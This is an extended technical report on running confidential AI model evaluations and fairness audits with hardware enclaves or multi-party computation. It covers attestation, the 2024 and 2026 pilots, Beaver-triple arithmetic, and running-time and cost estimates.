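Case B could run on a processor alone, because matching two files and counting approvals takes little computation. A large language model needs a GPU, a separate chip that does the arithmetic for neural networks. The processor's enclave doesn't cover the GPU, and the connection between them runs through parts of the machine that the operator controls, so the GPU needs its own protection.

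NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer this. In confidential mode, it blocks the rest of the machine from reading its memory. Schambach and colleagues describe how the GPU exchanges data with the processor's enclave. The two first agree on a shared key through a standard protocol called SPDM. Software in the enclave then encrypts each batch of weights or questions and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory outside the enclave. The GPU fetches the batch and decrypts it. The operator can see only encrypted data in the buffer, and the encryption method also exposes any attempt to alter it.

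Software inside the processor's enclave must also verify the GPU. It sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report. The software checks that the report's certificates trace back to NVIDIA and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads the reference measurements for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them one by one with those in the report.

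This exchange happens inside the machine, so the evaluator doesn't see it. If a developer hosts the test and leaves confidential mode off, the model would still give the same answers and the score would be correct, but the questions would cross the machine unencrypted. The evaluator should therefore make sure that the measured software won't start without a valid GPU report, or request the report directly. In ENCLAVEX, a separate service in its own enclave holds the decryption keys. It releases them only after receiving reports from both the processor and the GPU and checking the hash of the running application.

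### Upload, approval and the veto

In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator now uploads its 5,000 private questions and its marking code, and the developer uploads its private weights and the code that runs the model, each over an encrypted connection. Each side then downloads and reviews the other's code, which may be redacted, and PySyft runs nothing until both have approved.

So only the PySyft software enforces the veto, without help from the chip. Intel and AMD designed their enclaves to protect a customer from the company that operates the machine. In Case A, two customers share a virtual machine, with the weights and the questions in the same protected memory, and only software keeps one owner's program away from the other's asset. If a bug in PySyft let one approval count as two, the developer could run a program that printed every question, and the attestation report would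 still be valid. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a failure of this general kind in November 2026, when an intruder exploited software flaws in a commercial enclave service to run malicious code inside it while the hardware worked as intended.

An owner can reduce this risk by approving the code before giving the enclave access to its asset. In the 2024 pilot, the two sides approved the code before moving their assets into the enclave, so an owner who objected could withhold its asset, and no software bug could override that veto. In the 2026 procedure, the owners upload their assets before the review. An owner could still get nearly the same protection by uploading an encrypted file and sending the key only after approving the code. Once it sends the key, its veto depends on the software again.

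The host can also switch off the machine. If the developer hosts the test and receives the score first, it could respond to a bad score by shutting down the enclave before the evaluator gets the result, blaming a crash and asking for another run. Having the enclave send the score to the evaluator first can prevent this. Restarting also wipes any count of previous runs that the enclave kept in memory. But a new enclave needs new uploads, so each owner can keep its own count and refuse to upload again after the agreed number of runs.

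### From the run to the shutdown

Once both sides have approved, the marking program passes each question to the model and marks the answer. Say it counts 3,900 safe answers out of 5,000. The enclave encrypts this score for the recipients named in the plan and sends it to them. The evaluator knows that the score came from the agreed program because it arrived over a connection tied to the key in the attestation report. The enclave could also sign the score with its private key. Anyone could then check the signature against the attestation report and rebuild the software to see what produced the score.

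The enclave then shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key. Anything left in memory becomes unreadable, and so does anything on the disk, because the disk keys existed only in that memory. This is better than a promise to delete files, but it works only if the machine shuts down, so the agreed program should end the session itself rather than wait for the host to do it.

### The 2024 rehearsal

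In the 2024 pilot, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) rehearsed these steps with public assets. GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and the five rows of biology data for a confidential test from the institute.

Each organisation ran a PySyft server on its own small cluster. A third server ran in an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. To connect the three servers, the organisations had to open their firewalls to one another's machines, with approval from both sides. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues note that anybody could run such a service, but the owners have to trust whoever does. Both sides could read a log of every action, and the result went only to the researcher who had started the evaluation.

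The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and agreeing on the computation took the rest.

Neither number is much use for planning a real audit. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and five rows are too few for a meaningful test. The time people spend on the audit would probably grow as well. Trask and colleagues wanted to assess the bureaucratic burden, meaning the time each organisation needs to collect its internal approvals, but their figure comes from a call where everyone needed was already present and nobody had secrets at stake. Even so, participants found the technical detail excessive. They asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates.

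The pilot showed that two organisations could jointly approve a computation and get a result from a GPU enclave, but it couldn't show that either would trust the enclave with something valuable. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not reach the central milestone of protecting real confidential assets.

### The Gemini tests of 2026

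In the summer of 2026, AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the first tests with real secrets on both sides, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model ran in Google's own cloud on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, attached to an Intel processor with TDX. Google's software for running the model sat inside the enclave and communicated with the other programs through a channel internal to the machine, so the questions didn't have to cross a network.

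AVERI used reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions. MLCommons had obtained them under strict non-disclosure terms and hadn't shared them widely, even with the working groups that designed the benchmark. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute brought its own private questions, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

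In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt the answers that its staff graded. Google received a confidential report afterwards. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter that summarizes AVERI's own account, describes the report as qualitative with a small quantitative part. Nobody published a safety score for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the public learned only that the method works from start to finish.

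Isaac and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, state without qualification that the enclave prevents Google from seeing AVERI's questions. Trask and colleagues are more careful in their technical report, which lists three exceptions. One is the part of Google's code that AVERI had accepted without being able to inspect it. The other two concern the operating system and the attestation.

The enclave ran Google's Confidential Space as its operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without those keys can reproduce it. AVERI could check that the enclave was running a version Google had published, but couldn't independently confirm that this version came from the public source code. Software makers often avoid this problem by attaching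 the signature after building the file, which lets outsiders reproduce everything except the signature. Trask and colleagues leave the fix to future work.

The last exception seems the most serious. The attestation report was meant to let AVERI check Google's machine without trusting Google, but Google's own services signed and verified the report.

All three exceptions required AVERI to trust Google, which owned the model, operated the cloud, supplied the operating system and vouched for the result. The arrangement still gives good protection against accidents, such as questions ending up in a log that someone later uses as training data, and it hinders curious employees. It protects AVERI much less if Google deliberately cheats, although Google would have a lot to lose if anyone found out that it had tampered with a security product it sells to other customers.

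Google took a smaller risk because its weights never left its own cloud. It had to worry mainly about what AVERI's code might leak through the results. The model also wasn't among Google's most valuable. MINT Research notes that Google released the stable version in July 2025 and described it as the fastest and cheapest of the 2.5 family. A larger model wouldn't fit on one GPU, so the owners would need to protect the connections between many GPUs, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

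The evidence comes from the participants themselves, and half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said that AVERI took no payment for the work. MINT Research reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. None of this suggests that the test was unsound, and the report lists its exceptions openly, which counts in its favor. But no outside attacker has tried to extract the questions.

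The "world's first" label is fair if read narrowly. MLCommons had already used Confidential Space to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models, but combining one organisation's private language model with another's closed benchmark was new.

### What to check before uploading

An owner can withhold its asset until it has made each of the checks below. Several are easiest to try on mock data first. AVERI went ahead even though the signature and measurement checks were incomplete. Going ahead may be reasonable for a first trial with a company the evaluator broadly trusts, but it would be a poor precedent for an evaluator that suspects the developer of cheating.

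| Check | What the owner should find | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid certificates that lead back to the chip's manufacturer | A revoked certificate, or only the host's own assurance |
| Nonce | The number the owner has just sent | An old number or none |
| Firmware and mode | A version at or above the owner's minimum, with debugging off | An outdated version, or a debug or bypass mode |
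| Measurements | Values that the owner, or someone it trusts, obtained by rebuilding the software | Any mismatch, or a value that only the host can explain |
| Administrator access | No remote login, administrator sessions or memory copying | A mock run that someone can log in to |
| GPU | Confidential mode on, and measurements that match NVIDIA's references | No GPU report, or software that starts without one |
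| Connection | Encryption tied to the public key in the report | A different key |
| Approval | A program that waits for both owners | A mock run that starts after one approval |
| Output | The recipients, size and number of runs in the plan | An extra file, recipient or run |
| Shutdown | A program that ends the session after sending the result | An enclave that still responds after a mock run |

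## Running the same audit with multi-party computation

Before using an enclave, each owner checks one machine. MPC has no such machine, so the owners have to choose organisations instead. Case B is the easier audit to start with because it is almost entirely matching and counting.

### Choosing the computing parties

The lender and the agency can run the protocol between themselves, with one server each. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) use this arrangement in *Blind Justice* for a company that has built a decision-making model and a regulator that wants to check it. They considered letting every affected person take part instead, which would make the regulator unnecessary. But that would need far more computation and require everybody to be online at once.

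The owners can also have outside servers run the computation. Communications of the ACM's *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* explains that overhead often rises with the number of computing parties, so several owners may prefer to send their shares to two or three servers. Each server must belong to a separate organisation with its own administrators. A two-server setup would still run in one company's cloud account, but it would not protect the owners' data from whoever controls that account.

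If the data comes from volunteers, the choice may also affect how many take part. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about MPC audits of hiring software. Respondents trusted research centers more than commercial companies, and preferred having their data split between organisations to having it only anonymized. When they chose between complete scenarios, though, the audit's purpose and the payment mattered more to them than the privacy method. The choices were hypothetical, so real volunteers might behave differently.

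Suppose that in Case B a university runs Server 1 and an accounting firm runs Server 2.

### Matching the two files

The lender and the agency have to match their files without showing them to each other. Private set intersection finds the records that two lists have in common without revealing the others. Replacing each name with its hash isn't enough, because anyone could hash every name in a phone book and look for matches.

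LinkedIn's system for measuring racial bias, which Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, uses a cipher that gives the same result whichever party encrypts first. A public function turns each name into a number h. In Case B, the lender would raise h to a secret power j, and the agency would raise it to a secret power k:

(hʲ)ᵏ = (hᵏ)ʲ

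Take h = 3, j = 3 and k = 5, with arithmetic that wraps round at 23. The lender turns 3 into 3³ = 27, which wraps to 4, and the agency turns 4 into 4⁵ = 1,024, which wraps to 12. If the agency goes first, it gets 3⁵ = 243, which wraps to 13, and the lender turns 13 into 13³ = 2,197, which also wraps to 12. Anyone who sees two 12s knows that both records belong to the same person, but not who it is. Real systems use enormous numbers, because with numbers this small an attacker could try every power.

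Each owner also splits its private value for each person into two shares and encrypts one share for each server. The lender sends its rows to the agency with the names encrypted once. The agency encrypts the names again, shuffles the rows and forwards them to the servers. The agency sends its own rows through the lender in the same way. The servers pair the rows whose double-encrypted names match, and each server decrypts its own shares.

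Neither owner can tell which of its people are in both files, because it never sees its own rows after the second encryption. The servers see which rows match but have neither key, so they can't test a guessed name. They do learn how many people matched, so the plan should list that number as an output.

This kind of matching has to be exact. "Ana Pérez" and "Ana Perez" become unrelated numbers, whereas an ordinary program in an enclave could detect that the names are nearly the same. The owners have to standardize the names in their data by the same rules beforehand, or the two methods may count different people.

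### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose four people match. The lender supplies each decision x (1 for approved), and the agency supplies each group membership y.

| Applicant | Decision x | Group y | x × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Group 1 has three members and two approvals, a rate of 2/3. Subtracting these counts from the totals leaves group 0 with one member and one approval, a rate of 1/1.

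The servers do all this on shares, using arithmetic modulo 101, which wraps round to 0 at 101. The lender splits the first decision, 1, into 37 and 65, which add up to 102 and wrap to 1. It splits the second decision, 0, into 20 and 81. To add the decisions, Server 1 adds 37 and 20 to get 57, and Server 2 adds 65 and 81 to get 146, which wraps to 45. Adding 57 and 45 gives 102, which wraps to 1, the correct sum. Addition needs no messages between the servers because each works only with numbers it already has.

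Multiplication is harder. If x₁ and y₁ are Server 1's shares and x₂ and y₂ are Server 2's, then

(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

Each of the two middle terms combines numbers held by different servers. Server 1 can't send x₁ to Server 2, because Server 2 could add it to x₂ and learn the decision.

The standard solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver, who introduced it in 1991. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all split into shares before the real data arrives. For applicant 1, let a = 5, b = 7 and c = 35:

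| Value | Server 1's share | Server 2's share | Value modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 37 | 65 | 1 |
| y | 90 | 12 | 1 |
| a | 60 | 46 | 5 |
| b | 20 | 88 | 7 |
| c | 50 | 86 | 35 |
| d = x − a | 78 | 19 | 97, the same as −4 |
| e = y − b | 70 | 25 | 95, the same as −6 |

The servers send each other their shares of d and e, so both learn that d is −4 and e is −6. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

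xy = c + db + ea + de = 35 − 28 − 30 + 24 = 1

Each server has only its own shares of a, b and c, so it applies the formula to those shares. Only Server 1 adds de. Server 1 gets 50 − 80 − 360 + 24 = −366, which wraps to 38. Server 2 gets 86 − 352 − 276 = −542, which wraps to 64. These are shares of 1, since 38 + 64 = 102, which wraps to 1.

Revealing d is safe because a is random. The servers would see a d of −4 if x were 1 and a were 5, or if x were 0 and a were 4. The servers must use each triple only once. If they reused a for another applicant, subtracting one d from the other would show whether the two decisions differed. The four applicants therefore need four triples, although the servers can exchange all the d's and e's in one round of messages. A trusted dealer can prepare the triples, or the servers can generate them with a separate protocol. This work is part of preprocessing,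 which published running times often leave out.

### Releasing only the rates

At the end, each server sends the auditor its shares of the approvals and the group sizes. The auditor adds the shares and divides approvals by group size to get each group's rate. This reveals the counts as well as the rates. Dividing inside the protocol would hide the counts, but it takes a lot of computation. Osoba and colleagues instead hide them by multiplying the top and bottom of each fraction by the same secret random number. If that number were 17, the auditor would receive 34 and 51 instead of 2 and 3, and still get 2/3.

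When a rate is a ratio of simple counts, the disguise doesn't fully hide the group's size. For example, a rate of exactly 311/502 can come only from a group whose size is a multiple of 502. If group sizes are sensitive, the servers have to round the rate before releasing it.

The four-person example also breaks the minimum group size, since group 0 has only one member. The servers should check the group sizes before sending anything, which requires a comparison. A few comparisons add little overhead in Case B, but a language model needs a huge number.

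### Running a language model on shares

In Case A, the developer splits its weights into shares and the evaluator splits its questions. Shares are whole numbers, but weights are usually fractions. Processors normally handle fractions with floating-point arithmetic, which lets the decimal point move. Kilbertus and colleagues ruled out floating point because a single multiplication took more than 15 milliseconds in the best MPC software at the time. They used fixed-point numbers instead, as later systems generally do.

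A fixed-point system multiplies every number by a constant such as 4,096 and rounds the result. For example, 0.75 becomes 3,072 and 1.5 becomes 6,144. Their product, 18,874,368, is too large by a factor of 4,096, so the servers divide it by 4,096 to get 4,608, which represents 1.125. They have to repeat this rescaling throughout the model, and they can't simply divide each share by 4,096, because the shares may have wrapped round.

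Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which MPC handles fairly well on GPUs. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) identifies rescaling and nonlinear functions, the steps that are not just sums and products, as the main remaining sources of overhead. One common activation function, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, but even checking whether a number is negative is hard when each server holds only a share of it. The shares 37 and 65 represent 1, but neither server can tell from its own share whether the number is positive.

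Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, is worse:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The servers usually find the largest score first so that the exponentials don't overflow, then compute the exponentials and divide. A model does this many times for each word it reads or writes. Choosing the most likely next word from 32,000 possible words takes another 31,999 comparisons. Cryptographers often replace these functions with simpler ones. Kilbertus and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve in their small models with three straight lines, which worked at least as well as a more accurate approximation in all their experiments.

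Three other techniques help with these steps.

Garbled circuits are good at comparisons. One server writes the computation as a network of simple logic gates and creates two random keys for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the four possible results so that one key from each input wire unlocks only one of them. The second server gets the keys for the actual inputs and works through the network without knowing whether any key stands for 0 or 1. Evaluating the whole network takes only a few rounds of messages, but the tables of encrypted results are large.

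Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. The additive version, which LinkedIn uses, can add two encrypted numbers or multiply one by a known number. Fully homomorphic encryption can compute anything without messages passing back and forth, but Communications of the ACM describes it as generally slower than MPC. Many protocols use homomorphic encryption only for the table multiplications or to make Beaver triples.

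Function secret sharing reduces the messages needed for a comparison. During preprocessing, each server receives a key for a test, such as whether a number is below zero, and a share of a random number r. To test a secret number x, the servers reveal x + r, which discloses nothing about x, and each applies its key to that sum on its own. The two results are shares of the answer. Every comparison needs new keys, so much of the work moves into preprocessing. Ma and colleagues combined the comparisons in each nonlinear function and ran language models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as Sigma, an earlier system of this type. Their main setting has a public model and private questions, which is easier than Case A.

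The closest trial to Case A used Sigma. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a platform for testing private models on private benchmarks, where both owners must agree to each evaluation. They tested the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on a public word-prediction benchmark, with one server acting as the developer and another as the evaluator. Each example took about 12 seconds, compared with about 0.05 seconds in an enclave. Both assets were public and the researchers controlled both servers, so the trial tested the software but not trust between organisations.

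### What the servers are allowed to do

A protocol's guarantee depends on what behavior it allows for from the computing parties. Semi-honest security protects the inputs from parties that follow every step but study what they receive. Malicious security also covers parties that deviate from those steps. In the multiplication above, if Server 1 reported 39 instead of 38, the product would become 2, and a semi-honest protocol would not detect the error. In a common malicious protocol, the servers also hold shares of a check value, which is the real value multiplied by a secret number. To avoid detection, a server that changes its share would have to change the check to match without knowing the secret number.

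A second assumption concerns how many parties may be corrupt. Honest-majority protocols require more than half to be honest, so they can tolerate one corrupt server out of three but none out of two. Dishonest-majority protocols protect an honest party even if all the others are corrupt. An article in Communications of the ACM calls this the natural model, since each party has to trust only itself, but it requires more computing resources.

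These assumptions are separate, so a protocol that is "secure against a dishonest majority" isn't necessarily secure against cheating. Kilbertus and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and the MPC part of TRUCE all assume semi-honest behavior. A plan for a real audit should state both assumptions next to the protocol's name.

### Audits that have used MPC

LinkedIn's system is the strongest example because it is in regular use. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey. For the others, its Responsible AI team estimates probabilities for six census categories from surname and location. A product team holds v, a measure of how its ranking system treated each member. The result for group j is a weighted average, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that member i belongs to the group:

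μⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

The two teams match members with the cipher described earlier. The product team encrypts each v, the Responsible AI team multiplies it by the matching p and adds up the results, and the product team decrypts only the totals. An earlier paper, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), set out the privacy requirements, including an opt-out for members, but its demonstrations did not use the homomorphic encryption. Osoba and colleagues ran the full process, and its results on artificial data from 40,000 searches were within 0.0003 of the known answers.

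They then tested two real systems. The first ranks members, and the test found no significant sign that it ranked Black, Hispanic and Native American members unfairly in the top six places. The second recommends items to members, and its quality did not differ significantly among the six groups. These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they may seem, because members whose names and locations fit several groups count partly toward each, which shrinks any measured gap. In the second test, every group also scored below 80% of the system's score on its full test data, probably because the audit had to leave out members in other countries and some US states.

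The audit also took place inside one company. The Responsible AI team deletes its original table before the matched rows come back. If it secretly kept a copy, it could probably identify many rows from their unusual combinations of probabilities. That may be an acceptable risk between colleagues, but a lender and a public agency would need a stronger safeguard. The engineering was harder than the cryptography, and testing took at least ten times as much effort as for a comparable program run by one party.

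In July 2022, Meta began inviting US Instagram users to state their race or ethnicity in a survey run by the polling company YouGov. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) explains the design. Each respondent got a random identifier. YouGov knew the answer that went with each identifier, and Meta knew whose identifier it was, so they could match records without comparing names. YouGov split the answers into shares for outside institutions and deleted the originals within 30 days. Austin's *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (2021, later updated by Meta) names the institutions as Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and Oasis Labs, which helped design the system.

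To measure bias, Meta uploaded an encrypted number for each respondent, such as a classifier's output. The institutions computed the total for a chosen group, added noise and returned it for Meta to decrypt. Without the noise, Meta could upload 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else, and the total would reveal whether that person was in the group. According to Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI*, the system also uses range proofs, which show that an encrypted number lies within set limits. These could stop Meta from uploading a million instead of 1, which would make the noise too small to hide whether the person was in the group. Meta (2023) reported that the project had launched but gave no findings, so the project is evidence that organisations can agree on such a system, but not that it produced a useful audit.

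In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with the job site InfoJobs to adapt MPC to data protection law for a hiring audit in Spain. Under EU law, applicants can't easily give free consent to an employer that may reject them, so in the proposed system an independent organisation asks for their sensitive data after the hiring decision. It splits each answer into one share for the employer and one for itself. If someone declines, it splits a dummy value in the same way, so the employer can't tell who took part.

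The trial covered 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024. In a separate check on artificial data, the MPC results matched ordinary calculations to about nine decimal places. But InfoJobs acted as the independent organisation itself and used only age and gender, which it already had. The trial therefore shows that the calculation fits into a large company's systems, but not whether applicants would share more sensitive data or whether two separate organisations could keep the system running.

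*Blind Justice* comes closest to an audit by a regulator. People split their sensitive attributes between the company and the regulator, and the company's model stays secret from the regulator. The protocol checks whether the model meets a fairness rule, then computes a fingerprint of the approved model. On five public datasets with 512 to 65,536 people, the check took less than a second on a laptop, not counting preprocessing, for simple models with at most 62 input features. *Better Incentives* (Xu, 2025) describes a setup for a related audit of how hospital emergency departments prioritize patients, but not a completed audit. The data would be homomorphically encrypted so that no single organisation could decrypt it.

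Outside AI, separate organisations have used MPC on real data. He et al. cite the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which measures pay gaps by gender and race without any participant revealing its private data. Communications of the ACM describes a US system for Covid exposure notifications, in which a nonprofit and the National Institutes of Health ran the servers. Both projects produced simple statistics, as Case B would, but neither involved a company's secret language model.

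### Whether the outcome is "exactly the same"

OpenMined's claim about MPC is true of the final number in Case B if both methods match the same people, because the counts are whole numbers and need no rounding. The claim is too strong for Case A. Comparing both methods with the imaginary third party makes the differences easier to see.

**Privacy.** An enclave can hide the inputs as well as the third party would if the chip is secure, and MPC can do so if the computing parties don't pool their shares. An MPC protocol also reveals sizes, such as the number of records or the length of a question, unless the owners add padding. Enclaves need similar precautions. According to Communications of the ACM, some companies that claimed to run MPC efficiently on complex tasks were decrypting part of the data. Owners should therefore ask for a list of every value the protocol reveals during the computation.

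**Correctness.** Running a language model on fixed-point numbers may slightly change the scores it gives to possible next words. If two words are almost tied, the model may choose the other one, which can change the rest of the answer. Ma and colleagues found that their method preserved accuracy on the models they tested, so the effect on an overall score is probably small. The owners can check this by running public questions with and without MPC. A cheating server is a bigger problem, because a semi-honest protocol would not detect its false result. Ordinary MPC also lets only the parties that took part trust the result, unless the protocol produces a public proof, whereas an enclave can sign its result for anyone to check.

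Neither method can remove uncertainty caused by a small sample, and neither could the imaginary third party. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calculates the error for an audit that tests whether the true approval gap is at most t. The auditor accepts if the measured gap is at most t + 2δ, where δ is a chosen margin. If the true gap is above t + 4δ, the chance of wrongly accepting is at most 4 × exp(−2nδ²), where n is the size of the smaller group, even if the model's owner misbehaves. With 1,000 people in that group and a margin of 5 percentage points, this chance is at most 2.7%, but the guarantee only covers true gaps more than 20 percentage points above t.

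**Continuing veto.** MPC can protect an owner's veto better than an enclave can. If the protocol needs every server, an owner that runs one of them can stop any computation by refusing to take part. In an enclave, the veto depends on software once the owner has sent its decryption key. But if the owners give their MPC shares to outside servers, those servers could run another computation without the owners' approval. For a quarterly audit, the lender and the agency should either run the servers themselves or send new shares to outside servers each time and require their operators to delete the old ones.

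**Hidden architecture.** Rajore and colleagues confirm that an enclave can hide the model's architecture, as the third party would, but that MPC normally can't. This limit could rule out MPC for a developer in Case A, but it doesn't matter in Case B, where nobody runs the lender's model.

**Flexibility of code.** The imaginary third party can run any program, and an enclave can run most existing software unchanged, but specialists usually have to rewrite a program for MPC. An ordinary program can choose its next step based on a number. MPC servers can't see the number, so they generally have to compute every possible branch and select the right result afterward. A test in which a model browses the web or writes and runs code would be very hard to convert. In Case C, private set intersection could check whether any of the auditor's secret warning signs appear word for word in the logs, but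 reading a conversation to judge whether an agent had permission would require a whole language model.

**Delivery of the result.** The third party gives the score to everyone entitled to it, but in a two-party protocol, one party can learn the result first and then refuse to send the message the other needs. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can prevent this in general when half or more of the parties may be dishonest. Protocols with an honest majority can guarantee delivery. In LinkedIn's system, the product team decrypts the totals and is the first to see how its own product did. In Case A, the evaluator should get the final shares first, which is the same remedy as with an enclave.

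## Estimating running time, network traffic and cost

An MPC protocol may take hundreds of times as long as an enclave to produce the same score. Rajore and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, having run each of four evaluations on an unprotected machine, in an enclave and with MPC. Their figures date from 2024, so anyone planning an audit now should adjust them for newer hardware and software.

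### The same tests run three ways

Each machine had an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The unprotected and enclave runs used one machine each, and the MPC runs used two, joined by a 24 Gbps link. Besides Llama 2, the trial covered BERT-Base, a small language model that classifies sentences; Airavata, a language model for Hindi; and VGG16, which classifies images.

| Model | Samples | Unprotected (seconds per sample) | Enclave (seconds per sample) | MPC (seconds per sample) | Whole test with MPC | MPC traffic |
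|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 40 minutes | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 16.9 hours | 75,711 GB |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 17.6 hours | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16 | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 55 minutes | 3,167 GB |

The enclave added 1% to the running time for Llama 2 and 18% for BERT-Base, which processes each sample so quickly that a small fixed delay matters more. MPC took 232 times as long as the unprotected machine for Llama 2 and 1,461 times as long for Airavata. Because this multiple varies so much, seconds per sample is a safer starting point for an estimate than a general rule about how much slower MPC is.

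The Llama 2 test is about the size of Case A. In the enclave, 5,153 questions at 0.05354 seconds each take 276 seconds, or under 5 minutes. With MPC, the same number of questions at 12.269 seconds each takes 17.6 hours. These totals are projections, because Rajore and colleagues timed only ten samples of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) for each language model.

The enclave receives the model and the questions once, about 25.5 GB in total. The MPC servers exchange about 39 GB for every question. The 199,000 GB total probably counts traffic in both directions, which a 24 Gbps link of this kind can carry at the same time. Sending it all in one direction would take 18.4 hours, longer than the whole run. On a 1 Gbps connection, the traffic alone would take about 9 days if it flowed evenly in both directions at once, and over 18 days if the connection could carry only one direction at a time.

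### Longer answers, larger models and greater distances

In the Llama 2 test, the 12 seconds per question cover only the next word of a passage. A safety test often needs a paragraph, which takes longer because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through all the model's layers.

These short passes are slow under MPC. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) reports that a secure pass over one token takes about as long as a pass over several. Similarly, FuseFSS, the system built by Ma and colleagues, took 5.6 seconds to process 16 tokens with a 7-billion-weight Llama model and only 8.9 seconds to process 64, so a single token would probably take 4 to 5 seconds. At 4.5 seconds per token, 5,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take 4.5 million seconds, or 52 days. The run would take longer if the servers reprocessed the whole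 text for every new token instead of keeping their intermediate results.

An evaluator who plans to use MPC should therefore write questions with one-word answers where possible. These are also easy to mark, whereas marking a paragraph inside the protocol might require a second language model. If the questions need long answers, a public model can draft several tokens at a time for the secure protocol to check in one pass. If the protocol accepted an average of three tokens per pass, the 52 days would fall to about 17.

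Longer inputs also increase running time and network traffic. When Ma and colleagues lengthened the input to BERT-Base from 128 to 512 tokens, the running time rose from 1.1 to 5.3 seconds and the traffic grew sevenfold, because the model compares every token with every other.

Running time also rises with the size of the model. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the MPC system that TRUCE used. In that paper's tests, the system took 23 seconds with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 38 seconds with the 13-billion-weight version, slightly less than a proportional increase. If the time rose in proportion to model size, a model with 70 billion weights would take about two minutes per question on TRUCE's machines, and Case A would take about a week.

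Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their internal sub-networks for each token. This reduces computation less under MPC, because a server that could see which experts ran would learn something about the private question. A simple way to prevent this is to run every expert and secretly select the right results, but that eliminates the reduction. *SecMoE* (2026) describes a way to secretly choose the experts and run only those, but notes that models run under such protection are still smaller than unprotected ones.

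Distance matters because the servers keep stopping to wait for each other. Ma and colleagues estimate the time for one pass as

T = C + 2B/W + R × D

where C is the computing time, B is the data each server sends, W is the link's speed, R is the number of rounds of messages and D is the delay for a message to go there and back. For BERT-Base, C is 1.02 seconds and B is 0.89 GB. On a local network with a speed of 1 GB per second and a delay of half a millisecond, they project a total of 3.4 seconds. At 0.4 GB per second and 4 milliseconds, the total is 9.9 seconds.

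Both projections imply about 1,100 rounds. If one server were in London and the other in New York, with a delay of about 70 milliseconds per round, the rounds alone would take 78 seconds. BERT-Large has twice as many layers, and its projections imply twice as many rounds. If rounds keep growing in proportion to layers, the smaller Llama 2, with 32 layers, would need roughly 3,000 rounds, which would add three and a half minutes to each pass through the model at the same delay. Batching several questions into the same rounds reduces the waiting time per question but not the traffic.

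### What the MPC figures leave out

FuseFSS (Ma et al., 2026) is not enough faster than Sigma (Gupta et al., 2024) to change these conclusions. Its headline figures come from models with at most 1.3 billion weights, and on Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights it ran only 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast as Sigma. A similar gain would cut the running time for Case A from 17.6 hours to between 14 and 17. The largest model tested with FuseFSS had 8 billion weights, compared with 13 billion for Sigma.

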